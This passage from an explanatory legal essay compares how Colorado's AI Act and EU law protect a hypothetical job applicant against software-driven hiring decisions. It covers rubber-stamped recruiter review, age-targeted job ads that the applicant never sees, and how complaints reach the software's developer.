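Suppose the recruiter in each city has accepted the software's last 200 recommendations. This doesn't exempt the Denver employer from the Act. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) stresses that the Act has no general exception for human review, and an employer whose recruiter looked at little besides the score would struggle to rebut the presumption that the score mattered.

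In Vienna, the employer could claim that its decisions are not "solely" automated. European data protection authorities reject this claim when the human involvement is only token, and the SCHUFA ruling supports their view, but Ruth would have to show that the recruiter's part was token. Article 86 will help once it works in practice, because it applies when the employer decides "on the basis of" the software's output, even if a person took a real part in the decision.

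A record of constant agreement is good evidence of rubber-stamping. If a careful recruiter would disagree with the software 3 times in 100, the chance of 200 agreements in a row is about 1 in 440. Ruth can't see that record, so only an authority or a court could use it. In Colorado, a decision that went against the software can count as evidence of independent judgement. This gives employers a reason to let recruiters disagree, but also a reason to stage a few disagreements. The time a recruiter spent on each file would be harder to fake, as long as the employer's system records it automatically.

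### People who never applied

Ruth may lose a chance at a job before she can apply. An employer can use software to choose who sees its job advertisement on a social network. If the software picks mostly people under 35 and leaves her out, she may never learn that the job existed. Colorado's Act excludes advertising, so nobody owes her a notice or an explanation. Existing discrimination law may still apply, but she wouldn't know she had a reason to invoke it.

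The EU classes targeting job advertisements as a high-risk use of AI, so from December 2027 the employer may have to tell people that the software is sorting them. A notice in the advertisement wouldn't reach Ruth, because she doesn't see the advertisement. The social network could tell all its users that software decides which jobs they see, but she still wouldn't know which ones she missed.

Article 85 is more promising because the person complaining doesn't have to be the person harmed. An organisation could run a test with accounts that differ only in age and send the results to the authority. Colorado's attorney general can also read a complaint from such an organisation, but can't use the Colorado Act against an advertisement.

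Decisions can also harm people who share a household with the applicant. If software wrongly rejects Ruth for a flat, her partner and children lose the flat too. The landlord owes the explanation to Ruth, so her family depend on her to read it and dispute the rejection.

### From the employer to the developer

Ruth's complaint will usually go to the employer, which can correct her record but can't repair the software. Other employers that use the same software may never hear of the fault.

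In Colorado, most of the required information goes from the developer to the employer. The developer has to describe the software's known limits, give instructions for monitoring it and announce important updates. The Act doesn't require the employer to pass Ruth's complaint on to the developer. She can find out the developer's name by asking and write to the developer herself, but it doesn't have to answer her.

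The Act does give the developer a financial reason to listen when the error is discriminatory. In a discrimination case, the court divides responsibility between the employer and the developer according to their fault, and the developer can't use its contract to make the employer pay the developer's share. This protects Ruth only if she can show discrimination, so the developer faces no such risk from a program that misreads everybody's experience equally.

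Under the EU's AI Act, from December 2027, a deployer must monitor its high-risk software and, where relevant, report what it finds to the developer. The developer must collect and analyse such information for as long as the software is in use. If the deployer has reason to think that the software puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must also tell the authority and stop using the software. If the software breaks the Act's requirements, the developer must correct it for every customer.

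That route still starts with somebody at the Vienna employer recognising that Ruth's complaint is about a software fault. She might write only that the recruiter overlooked eight years of work, and the personnel department might apologise for the recruiter. The department would have to compare her CV with the data in the program's log to find the real cause. The EU requires deployers to keep those logs for at least six months, so if she complains in the seventh month, the log may already have been deleted.
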